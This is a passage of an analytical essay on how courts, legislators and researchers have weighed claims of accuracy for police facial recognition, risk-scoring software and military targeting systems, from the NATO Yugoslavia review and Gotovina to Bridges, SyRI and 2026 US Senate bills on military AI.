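But a railway trial with the same false alert rate had much weaker results. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group that opposes the technology, reports in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) that by June 2026 the British Transport Police had scanned more than 330,000 faces, with one false alert and no correct ones. That is a false alert rate of 0.0003%, even though the only alert was wrong. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that by September the force had spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces without making an arrest directly from facial recognition. At the Met's arrest rate, it would have made about 150. The watchlists and the people who use those stations may explain the difference, which does not show up in the false alert rate.

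Eight of the Met's ten false alerts involved Black people, far more than their share of London's population. The Met said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether that is right depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If the share was 40% and the software treated everyone alike, chance would produce eight or more Black people among ten false alerts about 1% of the time. If it was half, this would happen about 5% of the time. The Met's explanation is therefore plausible only if close to half of the people scanned were Black. Few people were affected, but the force plans to use the cameras more often.

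The match score required to trigger an alert also affects how results differ between groups. The Metropolitan Police says in *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* that it never sets this threshold below 0.6 and typically uses 0.64. It also says the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, found the system accurate and balanced by ethnicity and gender at those settings. Invented figures for two groups of a million innocent people show why the settings matter.

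| Threshold | Wrong alerts, group A | Wrong alerts, group B | Wanted people found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 100 | 400 | 95 in 100 |
| 0.60 | 10 | 20 | 90 in 100 |
| 0.64 | 0 | 1 | 80 in 100 |

At a threshold of 0.56, the software is clearly worse for group B. At 0.64, the same software makes too few errors for a tester to find a significant difference between the groups. The higher threshold is better for passers-by, since hardly anyone in either group is wrongly flagged. But a police force that lowered the threshold to catch more wanted people could not rely on the test result at 0.64 as evidence that the groups were treated equally.

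These results also do not apply to retrospective facial recognition, in which police search stored photographs for a match to an image from an investigation. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, describes an official inspection published in November 2026. Inspectors found that the software was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead and needed further enquiries, and in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on the results. This is direct evidence that some officers checked the software's output too little, but the inspectors did not establish that claims about its accuracy were the reason.

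The useful figures for judging fair balance are how many people the police scan for each arrest and how serious the cases are. The Met scanned more than 3,100 people per arrest. Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge* reports that 549 of the 962 people arrested were wanted by the courts, for reasons that could range from a missed hearing to a serious charge. More than a quarter of the arrests involved violence against women and girls, including suspected rapes. Necessity depends on how many of the 962 the police could have found by visiting their homes.

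The Met also claims a wider benefit from a pilot in Croydon, south London, where it mounted cameras on street furniture from October 2025 to March 2026. More than 470,000 people walked past them, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). Police made 173 arrests. The force says that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the same period a year earlier (Metropolitan Police, *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*, 2026). At one arrest every 35 minutes, the cameras would have run for only about 100 hours in six months. They might have deterred some offenders, but the fall in crime is weak evidence of this without figures for similar areas that had no cameras.

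## How courts have weighed claims of accuracy

Unlike reporters and campaigners, judges can order a government to produce documents and can hear experts from both sides, but they have seldom used these powers to test a claim of accuracy. In eleven court cases and one review by war crimes lawyers between 2000 and 2026, the outcome usually depended less on how accurate a technology was than on which side had the burden of proof. A prosecutor must prove a war crime, so doubt about where a gun was aimed helps the accused, whereas under European human rights law a government must justify restricting a right, so doubt about its software can count against it.

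### NATO's bombs over Yugoslavia

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 11 weeks in 1999. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) could prosecute war crimes by any side, and its prosecutor asked a committee whether she should investigate the alliance. The committee's *Final Report to the Prosecutor* (2000) recommended against an investigation. She accepted the advice, according to Amnesty International (2000).

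Critics had argued that NATO's pilots flew too high to tell soldiers from civilians. The committee accepted that a pilot at 15,000 feet might be unable to verify a target with the naked eye, but concluded that modern technology had let NATO distinguish military targets from civilian ones in the vast majority of cases. It also reasoned that if precautions worked in a very high percentage of cases, a few failures did not necessarily make them inadequate.

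That is a sensible way to judge a whole system of precautions, but it can hide how much of the harm came from a few incidents. The ICTY committee listed ten incidents that each killed ten or more civilians. By its figures, these incidents killed between 266 and 310 people, more than half of the roughly 500 civilians who died in the campaign. NATO flew over 10,000 strike sorties, so its precautions could have worked more than 99% of the time and still failed in the incidents that killed most of the civilians.

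The committee also had little independent evidence for its view of NATO's technology. It worked only from documents, did not visit Yugoslavia, and relied heavily on NATO's press statements. CBS News (2000) reported that it did not interview the people who directed or carried out the bombing. In February 2000 it sent NATO a list of questions, some about specific incidents. NATO replied three months later in general terms.

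In one incident, much depended on details that only NATO had. On 12 April 1999 an aircraft fired two guided bombs at a railway bridge in the Grdelica gorge and hit a passenger train, killing at least ten people. NATO said the train had appeared too late for the crew to react. Ekkehard Wenz, a German who studied the cockpit footage, argued that the crew had more time than NATO claimed. The committee thought the crew probably had less than eight seconds even by his estimate. Its members disagreed about whether dropping the second bomb was reckless, but advised against an investigation.

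The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade involved no such doubt about the weapons. The bombs hit the building that the crew had aimed at, which American intelligence officials had mistaken for a Yugoslav military supply office. The error was therefore in identifying the target, before the bombing began. The committee thought it wrong to blame the crew for the bad information or to hold senior leaders criminally responsible for it, and it found nobody else to prosecute.

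The committee finally explained that in every case either the law was not clear enough or an investigation was unlikely to produce enough evidence. Amnesty objected that the committee had not said what difficulties it expected in gathering evidence, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2000). The legal standard was high, because the crime required intention or recklessness, not just carelessness. But this is one of the clearest cases of a claim of precision reducing scrutiny, since the committee treated NATO's general record as a reason not to look harder at its worst failures.

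### The 200-metre margin

In August 1995 the Croatian army recaptured territory that rebel Serbs had held for four years, and shelled Knin and three other towns. The ICTY's trial judges had to decide whether the gunners under General Ante Gotovina had aimed at civilian areas. They inferred the targets from where the shells landed, much as Schmitt suggests investigators could do with guided bombs. In their 2011 judgment they treated any shell that landed within 200 metres of a known military target as aimed at that target, and concluded that the army had deliberately fired the rest at civilian areas. They convicted Gotovina of war crimes and crimes against humanity and sentenced him to 24 years in prison.

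Doubling the margin from 200 to 400 metres quadruples the area it covers around each target, from about 13 hectares to about 50. In a small town with several military buildings, most of the suspicious craters could then count as ordinary misses.

In 2012 the appeals judges agreed unanimously that the trial judges had been wrong to use a 200-metre margin, because no evidence at the trial had pointed to that figure and the judges had not explained how they arrived at it. They had also applied the same margin to all four towns, although the accuracy of artillery depends on the distance to the target, the wind and the air temperature.

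The appeals judges then acquitted Gotovina by three votes to two. The majority thought the finding of unlawful shelling could not stand without the margin, partly because some of the distant shells might have been aimed at moving military targets. The two dissenting judges thought other evidence could support the finding, including Gotovina's order to put the towns under artillery fire.

The appeal established that judges need evidence for any figure they use, but it did not produce a better margin of error. The need for evidence is hard to dispute, though prosecutors will often struggle to get it because the attacking army has the records of its guns.

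The trial judges had also found it disproportionate for the army to fire 12 shells at an apartment building where it believed the Serb leader, Milan Martić, might be. The appeals judges objected that the trial judges had not concretely assessed the military advantage or made any findings about the resulting damage and casualties. The first objection is fair, but the second is odd because the rule concerns expected harm.

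### Duties to check and investigate

Israel's Supreme Court considered the targeted killing of suspected militants in 2006. The organisations that brought the case said that by the end of 2005 such attacks had killed almost 300 members of armed groups and about 150 people near them. The government argued that it attacked only in exceptional cases, when it had no alternative.

The judges held that some targeted killings were lawful and some were not, and set conditions for deciding which. They did not try to settle whether the attacks had been accurate or proportionate. The army needs well-founded information about the person's role and bears a heavy burden of proof. It must verify carefully in cases of doubt, and it may not kill someone if it can use a less harmful method such as arrest. After each attack on a civilian suspected of taking part in hostilities, a thorough, independent investigation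 must examine how precisely the army identified the target and the circumstances of the attack.

Few courts have asked for as much as these judges, who required someone outside the chain of command to check the army's identification accuracy. If Abraham's sources are right that officers approved each name from Lavender in about 20 seconds, it is difficult to see how they met the court's conditions.

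But the ruling left the government to decide how to carry out the investigations, and one well-known example shows their limits. In July 2002 an Israeli aircraft dropped a one-ton bomb on a house in Gaza, killing Salah Shehadeh, a Hamas commander, and more than a dozen civilians. After a related court case, the government appointed a commission, which reported in 2011, almost nine years after the strike. It found the harm disproportionate and blamed faulty intelligence for the incorrect forecast, but did not recommend prosecuting anyone.

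The European Court of Human Rights examined an investigation of this kind in *Hanan v Germany* (2021). In September 2009, Taliban fighters stole two fuel tankers near Kunduz, Afghanistan, which then got stuck in a river. Georg Klein, a German colonel, ordered American aircraft to bomb them. The bombs hit the tankers, but many of the people around them were civilians. The strike killed two young sons of Abdul Hanan, an Afghan villager.

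The important claim was about identification. Colonel Klein's informant said that only insurgents were at the tankers, and Klein's staff repeatedly asked the informant to confirm it. German prosecutors closed the case because they concluded that Klein had not expected to kill civilians. Hanan argued that their investigation had been inadequate.

The European judges found no violation. They noted that the prosecutors had relied not only on Klein's account but also on recordings of his staff's radio conversations with the pilots and thermal images from the aircraft. Like the data tapes from the *Vincennes*, these records were made before anyone had a reason to change them. The judges also accepted that the exact number of victims did not affect Klein's criminal liability, which depended on what he believed.

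The judges checked whether there was evidence for the belief, but they had no reason to ask how often informants in Kunduz were right. Someone can act honestly on a source that is usually wrong. A court would have to ask about the source's record to decide whether relying on it was reasonable, but the German offence required more than an unreasonable mistake.

Germany's Constitutional Court applied a different test in July 2025, in a case about Ramstein, an American airbase in Germany that relays signals to drones. Two Yemeni men whose relatives had died in a 2012 drone strike wanted the German government to ensure that American strikes using the base complied with international law. A lower court partly agreed with them in 2019, but another court overturned its decision.

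Germany's constitutional court held that the state can have a duty to protect people abroad. The duty applies only if there is a sufficient link to German state authority and a serious danger of systematic violations of international law. The court found no such danger because the American criteria for deciding who was a lawful target were legally defensible.

That reasoning concerns the definition of a target, not how well the United States applied it. A government could have a defensible definition of a fighter and still misidentify one person in three. The requirement that violations be systematic also resembles the NATO committee's reasoning, since individual disasters matter little unless they form a pattern. Proving a pattern would require the strike-by-strike records that governments have usually withheld.

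### Risk scores and hot spots in American courts

American judges have faced claims about software that predicts crime, but under rules that give them little reason to measure its errors.

In 2013 Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing from the police and to driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report containing scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk that someone will reoffend. The judge mentioned the high scores when he explained the prison sentence. Loomis argued on appeal that he could not challenge the accuracy of the scores because the company kept its method secret.

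Wisconsin's Supreme Court rejected Eric Loomis's appeal in *State v Loomis* (2016). The judges reasoned that he could check the answers and public records that went into his risk score, even if he could not see how the program weighted them. They discussed studies of the program's accuracy, including one from New York that found its performance satisfactory and others that raised doubts, but did not decide which were right. Nobody had completed a study of the scores' accuracy for offenders in Wisconsin.

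The court required any report containing the scores to warn the sentencing judge that the method is secret, that it has not been validated locally, and that some studies suggest the program rates too many minority offenders as high risk. Judges may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or make it the determining factor in a sentence. The court upheld the sentence because the sentencing judge had other reasons for it.

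One useful warning is that the program can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual. If 60% of people with Loomis's score reoffend, the score does not show whether he will be one of them. But the court left each sentencing judge to decide, without a tested error rate, how much weight a score deserves, and warnings are a weak substitute for that rate.

In *United States v Curry* (2020), police were patrolling an area of Richmond, Virginia, where there had been several recent shootings, when they heard gunfire. They arrived within about 35 seconds, began stopping men who were walking away, and found a revolver on Billy Curry. A federal appeals court held that the stop violated the Fourth Amendment because the officers had no suspicion of Curry in particular, and the emergency did not excuse that.

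The judges argued about predictive policing in their separate opinions. J. Harvie Wilkinson, dissenting, feared that the ruling would undermine efforts to send officers to places where data showed that crime was likely. Stephanie Thacker replied that such predictions are only as good as their data, and that biased data would send officers back to the same Black neighbourhoods. Neither side had an error rate for the patrols. The majority did not need one, because even a perfect forecast would not have singled out Curry.

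### When governments must justify their software

The Dutch government created SyRI (System Risk Indication) to look for welfare and tax fraud. SyRI combined up to 17 kinds of government data and used a risk model to select people to investigate. Officials had used it in poorer neighbourhoods. The government told the District Court of The Hague that the model made a simple comparison of data and did not use self-learning software. It refused to disclose the model or the risk indicators, arguing that fraudsters could use them to avoid detection.

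In February 2020 the judges held that the law behind SyRI violated Article 8. They accepted that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim but found that the law failed to strike a fair balance, because they could not check the government's description of the system and the people it flagged could not check the reasons. The government did not appeal.

Loomis and the opponents of SyRI faced similar secrecy, and neither court learned how accurate the software was, but Loomis lost and the opponents of SyRI won. The Wisconsin judges put the burden on Loomis to show that the score was unreliable, which he could not do without knowing how it was calculated. In the Dutch case, the judges expected the government to show that its system was fair, and it could not do this without disclosing the model.

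In June 2022, the European Union's Court of Justice considered the error rate of automated checks on airline passengers. An EU law requires airlines to give governments their passengers' booking data, which computers compare with police databases and lists of risk criteria. The judges noted that in 2018 and 2019, human review found that at least five out of six people flagged by the automated checks were false matches. The positive predictive value was therefore at most about 17%.

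The judges thought the errors made the system less suitable but not unsuitable, because it had still helped to identify dangerous passengers. This shows how little the rational connection test demands. The errors did affect the safeguards the judges required. They insisted that a person review every match before the authorities act on it, and they ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria, partly because a passenger could not find out why such a system had flagged him. They also confined the scheme to terrorism and serious crime with a link to air travel.

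Officials rule out most of this system's false matches by checking records. Clearing five people this way burdens each of them much less than having police stop them at the gate.

In February 2023, Germany's Constitutional Court ruled on laws in Hesse and Hamburg that allowed police to use data analysis software. Hesse was using software from Palantir to link police databases and find connections between people. The judges accepted that such analysis could help prevent serious crime, but held that both laws allowed it in too wide a range of situations. They said the rules for using such software must be stricter the more complex it is and the more prone it is to error and discrimination. The judges were reviewing the wording of the laws, so they did not measure how often the software was wrong.

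### From Cardiff to London

Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, believed that South Wales Police had scanned his face at a protest and while he was Christmas shopping. He lost in the High Court in 2019 but got permission to appeal (Law Gazette). In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour on several points, most importantly that the force's policy left officers too free to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras.

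He lost on proportionality. His lawyers argued that the judges should add up the effect on everyone the cameras had scanned. The judges replied that the effect on each person was negligible, and that weighing it was "not a question of simple multiplication". On this view, scanning 100,000 innocent people is hardly worse than scanning one. The rule for attacks is similar, because each strike is judged separately. This reasoning is defensible for an interference as brief as a deleted scan, but less convincing for wrongful stops, where the number of people affected should matter a great deal to a court.

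The judges were stricter about bias. British public authorities must consider how their policies affect people of different races and sexes. A police witness said he had seen no sign that the software treated groups differently, and described the race and sex of the people it had flagged. But the force had deleted the data on everyone who did not match, so it did not know how many people of each race and sex had walked past. If a quarter of false alerts involved women, that could show bias or reflect a crowd that was three-quarters men. The manufacturer kept the details of its training data confidential. The judges did not find that the software was biased, but they held that the force had broken the law by never checking for bias, either itself or through an independent party.

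This is the clearest example of judges refusing to accept an untested claim. It seems to have had an effect beyond Cardiff. London's Metropolitan Police commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, which reported in 2023, to test its software for bias. Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues say the police rely on that test to satisfy their equality duties.

The test came up in the next big case, *Thompson and Carlo*, which Shaun Thompson brought with Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch. Holgate and Farbey record the police's statement that, in the test, the software wrongly flagged 1 person in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000 names and 1 in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000. The police also said that the test had found no statistically significant differences by race or sex. They reported one false alert for every 33,435 faces in roughly the first eight months of 2024, when 2.1% of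 their alerts were false.

Nobody challenged any of this or directed the judges to the text of the laboratory's report. A longer watchlist gives each passer-by more people to be mistaken for, and the test figures in the judgment show errors rising about tenfold when the list is ten times longer. Between September 2024 and May 2025, the police used lists of 15,537 names on average and as many as 19,199. If errors keep rising in proportion, the test setting would give about 1 wrong alert per 3,900 people with the average list. The police had by then chosen a stricter setting, and their real error rate was far lower, so this may have caused no problem. But the test did not use lists as long as the real ones, and a claimant with a reason to do so could have asked why.

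The claimants had no such reason, because they had chosen to argue only about the policy's clarity. They hired a mathematician, Martin Utley, who first estimated that the police could use the cameras in 85% of London, and later reduced this to 62%. The police said that only 7.6% of the city was both in a crime hot spot and physically suitable. The judges, Holgate and Farbey, found these figures irrelevant. They saw "no inherent link between the area covered by a policy and its lawfulness" and refused to admit Utley's reports.

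In April 2026 the judges dismissed the claim. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), they found that the police's 2024 policy had rules on watchlists and locations that the policy in *Bridges* lacked. The 2024 policy also requires a senior officer to assess proportionality before each deployment, including whether a less intrusive method would work, so the police do this weighing themselves. Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment* quotes the judges as saying that the claimants had "no more than faintly asserted" a risk of racial discrimination.

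The court ruled that the rules were clear, but Mark Rowley, the head of the Metropolitan Police, publicly treated the judgment as evidence that the cameras were accurate. Police Professional's *MPS wins judicial review over use of LFR* quotes him as saying the judgment showed that fairness and accuracy had been part of the design from the beginning. He also cited 12 false alerts among more than three million faces in a year. That figure is impressive, but the judges had not tested it, and they had stressed that the merits of the technology were not their concern.

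Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, argues that the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered, including whether the results justify the number of people scanned. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, a public body that took part in the case, calculated that the average deployment found 0.06% of the people on the watchlist. For an average list, that is about nine people, out of some 13,000 faces. Oswald and her colleagues ask whether the police could have achieved more with the same time and money. They add that the police delete each watchlist afterwards, so nobody can independently check whether the cameras missed people who walked past.

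Big Brother Watch said after the ruling that Thompson had decided to appeal. The police had already paid him a settlement over the 2024 stop and had rewritten their policy after he began his case, removing some broad categories of people from their watchlists.

### Who has to prove it

The twelve rulings fall into four groups. The table counts the NATO committee as if it were a court.

| What happened to the claim of accuracy | Rulings |
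|---|---|
| The judges accepted it, or deferred to officials | NATO review, *Hanan*, Ramstein, *Loomis* |
| The judges demanded evidence or an independent check | Israel's targeted killings, *Gotovina* appeal, SyRI, *Bridges* |
| The judges considered a measured error rate and upheld the scheme | EU passenger data |
| The judges decided the case on other grounds | *Curry*, German data analysis, *Thompson and Carlo* |

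Twelve well-known cases can't show how often courts defer, and some of them could go in more than one row. *Hanan* depended partly on good recordings, and the Dutch judges ruled on secrecy as much as on proof. But three of the four cases in the top row concern war, where outsiders have the least access to evidence. The law also requires less there. Criminal courts look at what a commander believed, and the German judges looked for systematic violations, so an ordinary error rate may not affect either decision. Nasu argues that because of such limits on what courts can do after the event, they apply the law differently from commanders deciding beforehand, even where everyone agrees on the rules.

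Requiring proof did not consistently favor one side. Missing evidence led to a general's release in *Gotovina*, where the prosecution had to supply it, and to the end of a surveillance scheme in the Netherlands, where the government had to.

Only the NATO committee clearly treated a reputation for precision as a reason to look less closely. In most of the other cases where judges did not test accuracy, they could decide the legal question without doing so, and might not have tested it even if nobody had claimed the technology was precise. Whether a court examines accuracy therefore depends heavily on how lawyers frame the case. After the claimant in *Bridges* lost on proportionality and won on clarity, later claimants probably saw clarity as the stronger argument. As a result, the accuracy of London's cameras went unexamined in the case that offered the best opportunity to examine it.

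## How legislators have responded to claims of accuracy

Unlike judges, who must wait for a dispute, legislators can demand test results before anyone uses a system. American and European lawmakers have seldom done this. Most of their rules require officials to test software, keep records or get approval, but do not set a minimum accuracy.

### Reporting civilian deaths

In July 2016 President Obama ordered the government to publish yearly figures on its strikes outside areas of active hostilities, including civilian deaths. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence released totals for 2009 to 2015 the same day. In December 2017 Congress required the Defense Department to report each year on civilian casualties from all its operations. President Trump cancelled Obama's reporting rule in March 2019, and his officials said the newer law had made it unnecessary. But that law did not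 cover the CIA, so the agency no longer had to account publicly for its drone strikes.

Both rules depended on the government's own count, which Khan and Gopal's survey in Iraq suggests missed many deaths.

The Pentagon tried to improve its count of civilian casualties in 2022, after press reports of botched air strikes in Afghanistan and Syria. It adopted a Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan with more than 100 reforms over four years, according to Just Security. The plan put staff at the regional commands to assess reported harm and advise on where civilians were, and it created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Congress wrote the centre into law in 2023, according to Madison Hunke of the Center for Civilians in Conflict.

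The second Trump administration started dismantling the programme almost immediately. Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that officials had to submit plans for closing the centre from the administration's first day, although closing it formally requires Congress's approval. According to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*, in May 2025 the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law. The law stayed in force, but the centre's staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year (The Intercept, 2026).

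In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general reported in *Evaluation of the DoW's Implementation of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2026) that the plan had made real progress until 2025, but that the cuts that followed might break federal law (Stars and Stripes (2026)). Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the Army's leader at a hearing, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm." Ten Democratic lawmakers sent a letter of protest to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, in which Crow and Warren cited reports that about 90% of the programme had been cut.

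The inspector general also noted that the military had stopped funding a database of civilian harm. On the day his report came out, the commander of the Iran war dismissed reports of civilian casualties and said the United States had no means of corroborating reported strikes on schools and hospitals (The Intercept). The database could have helped corroborate them. The centre has since been developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments, but without good records of past cases it would be hard to tell whether the assistant's conclusions were right.

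### The Senate's bills on military AI

Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares six of the bills on military AI that senators introduced in the spring of 2026.

| Proposal | Before use | During and after use |
|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin) | Bans AI nuclear launches, some domestic surveillance, and killing by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment | Notice to Congress within five days of any waiver for an autonomous weapon |
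| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand) | Realistic tests, legal review and a senior official's written approval | Logs that investigators can use, continuous monitoring |
| HALO Act (Schiff) | Tests in settings with realistic numbers of civilians | A named commander responsible for attacks, a repository of failures |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility Act (Kelly) | Designs and tests that help commanders understand the weapon | Retained records of targeting decisions |
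| RAIDA Act (Coons and Reed) | Testing and certification of autonomous weapons | Continued evaluation in service |
| WARP Act (Kelly and Cotton) | None | A study of how AI affects soldiers' skills |

Most of the bills concentrate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input. Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* also covers software that only recommends targets, so it would apply to the Maven Smart System. An under secretary of defense or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to approve each type of system in writing, and the Pentagon would normally have to tell Congress 15 days before first using it. The logs the bill requires might have settled whether AI helped choose the target in the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. The bill also requires tests but sets no minimum score, so an official could approve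 a system that was wrong one time in three, provided the tests had measured that error rate and someone had recorded it.

According to Just Security, none of the bills addresses investigations of strikes in which AI contributed to civilian harm. Gillibrand's bill requires that the person responsible for a system have the power to pause it, but a grave mistake would not automatically trigger a pause. Human Rights Watch wants governments to stop using AI as the basis for targeting until they have rules on human control, reliability and transparency.

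### A tested error rate as a condition

Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* is the only one of the six that ties the use of a weapon to a measured figure. It would let the defence secretary waive the ban on autonomous killing for up to a year in extraordinary circumstances. He would first have to certify that the system was no more likely to produce a result "inconsistent with commander intent" than trained people doing the same job under the same conditions.

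This demand is much stricter than a general duty to test. Just Security reports that Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time in early trials, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. Software with that record would fail Slotkin's test, whatever its makers claimed about its precision.

The test has weaknesses, though. A result can match the commander's intent and still be a disaster, as in Minab, where the missile apparently hit its intended target. Slotkin partly addresses this by also requiring the secretary to send Congress test results on misidentified targets. The secretary needs a documented human error rate for comparison, but the Pentagon has been cutting the staff and records that would help establish one. Nobody outside the Pentagon would have to check his figures.

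Comparing accuracy rates also leaves out the number of targets. According to Just Security, the United States reportedly selected ten times as many targets on the first day in Iran as it could have processed before Maven. Suppose Maven improved until it was right 85% of the time, slightly better than the analysts' 84%. Analysts choosing 100 targets would make 16 mistakes, while software choosing 1,000 would make 150.

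Chris Coons and Jack Reed's bill would exempt some weapons from review requirements if people supervised them continuously, Congress did not object, and the defence secretary determined that they were "safer and more reliable" than the alternatives. The secretary might be right about a particular weapon, but the exemption would remove some of the reviews that could reveal a mistake.

### The defence bill and the September hearing

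Legislators have pursued these ideas mainly through the annual defence policy bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version in June 2026, drawing mostly on Coons and Reed's text. According to Xiaodon Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's version would require covered systems to record the data and logic they used to select targets. The Pentagon would have to test the systems in realistic conditions and keep a repository of failures and near misses. The bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI.

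The committee adopted Slotkin's bans without her waiver. Omitting the waiver makes the ban on autonomous killing stricter but removes the only explicit comparison with a human error rate. The remaining testing duty would fall to an office whose budget the Pentagon proposed to cut by two-thirds.

Section 1046 of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) would require a report on the Pentagon's progress in carrying out its civilian harm policy. Another section would make AI contractors notify the Pentagon of acute national security risks, such as stolen models, within 72 hours and recertify their disclosures every 90 days. In October a bipartisan group proposed similar reporting rules for large AI contractors (Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The contractors' duties mainly concern spying, theft and models that behave dangerously, so they might not cover a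 program that mistook a school for a barracks.

The House version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon, but one section is broader than many of the Senate bills. That section would require the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, to cover AI that recommends or materially influences decisions to use force. The update would have to address testing, traceability and human intervention. President Trump separately ordered a rewrite of the directive in June, so the section's effect would depend largely on which instructions the Pentagon followed.

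Neither version was law by mid-October. The full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's had cleared only its committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). A vote to begin debate in the full Senate had failed 50 to 46 in July, short of the 60 votes it needed (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). Negotiators normally merge the two versions around the end of the year.

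At a hearing on 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This concern applies to nearly all the bills, because they rely on a person making the final decision. None of the bills specifies how much time that person needs. An officer who had 72 seconds for each target, as Maven's advertised pace implies, could comply with a rule requiring human approval and still approve a target based on an old photograph.

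If an outdated entry caused the Minab strike, the software could have passed every test and still displayed that entry. The Senate bill's record-keeping rule would probably help investigators of such a strike more than its testing rule would.

### Accuracy in European law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not regulate targeting in war. It does cover much police software. Article 15 requires "high-risk" systems, including most facial recognition, to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and their makers must state in the instructions what that level is and which metrics they used.

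The EU AI Act sets no minimum accuracy, so a company could meet its duty by declaring a low false positive rate even if most of the alerts on the street were wrong. A declared figure is still useful because a court or journalist could compare it with the system's results in use. The accuracy rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for systems that produce such alerts.

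For live facial recognition the Act relies mainly on limiting its purpose. Since February 2025 it has barred police from using the cameras in public places except to:

- search for victims of certain crimes, such as trafficking, and for missing people;
- prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack;
- find suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

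A country must also pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions. Officers must weigh the harm they expect without the cameras against the effect on the rights of everyone concerned. A judge or independent authority must also agree, normally in advance, that the use is necessary and proportionate. London's police arrested many people wanted by the courts, but a missed hearing alone would not meet the European test, however accurate the cameras were.

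The Act also bans software that relies solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. It does not ban forecasts of where crimes will happen, such as PredPol's.

Britain has had no statute specifically for police facial recognition. In December 2025 the Home Office opened a consultation on one, including when police should be able to use the technology and whether a new body should oversee it. Until Parliament passes such a law, the police will rely on general human rights, equality and data protection law and on their own policies. Parliament has a reason to include testing by ethnic group in the law, because inspectors found that software for searching stored photographs wrongly flags more people from ethnic minorities. A law that covered only when police may use the cameras would not address those errors.

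### Scandals and error rates

Legislators have mostly responded to scandals. The Pentagon adopted its 2022 plan after journalists exposed particular strikes, although Khan and Gopal had published their much higher estimate of the error rate in Iraq almost five years earlier. The Senate's rules on military AI followed a dispute with Anthropic, an AI company that refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) links the two in its title. The dispute helps explain why the Senate's bans cover those two uses, while software that recommends targets faces only testing, training and record-keeping rules.

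Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Georgia, told Small Wars Journal (2026) that Congress was responding to fears of legal and ethical exposure if autonomous weapons killed civilians with no clear human decision-maker. A lower error rate would not remove this concern, because it is about who would answer for a mistake.

Legislators may support a system even after its error rate is published. Chicago's councillors had known about the inspector general's findings on ShotSpotter for three years when most of them voted in 2024 to keep the system. Supporters argued that it brought help to shooting victims sooner, but Mayor Brandon Johnson ended the contract.

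Santa Cruz, California, was one of the first cities to use PredPol's software. In June 2020 it became the first American city to ban predictive policing, and its mayor, Justin Cummings, said the technology could be biased against people of colour. The council acted three years before The Markup counted how few of the software's predictions came true in Plainfield. But the council can still approve a system if it finds that the system is supported by peer-reviewed research, will protect civil rights and will not perpetuate bias. This exception sets no numerical threshold, but it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the software.

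## Experiments on the public, soldiers and judges

Legislators and judges rarely reveal whether a claim of accuracy changed their minds, and they may not know. Researchers can test the effect of such a claim by giving randomly assigned groups versions of the same story that differ only in the claim. If the groups answer differently, the claim is the likely reason. Political scientists have run such experiments on the public and, less often, on soldiers. The results are fairly clear about how accuracy affects support for a strike, but much less clear about whether it makes people check less carefully.

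### Disappointment after a precise strike

Walsh expected people who hear about precise weapons to tolerate fewer civilian deaths. In the first of Walsh's two experiments, the prospect of civilian casualties reduced support for an attack more than the prospect of military casualties or failure did. In the second, people who read about precision weapons tolerated civilian harm less than people who read about other weapons, even though the outcome was the same.

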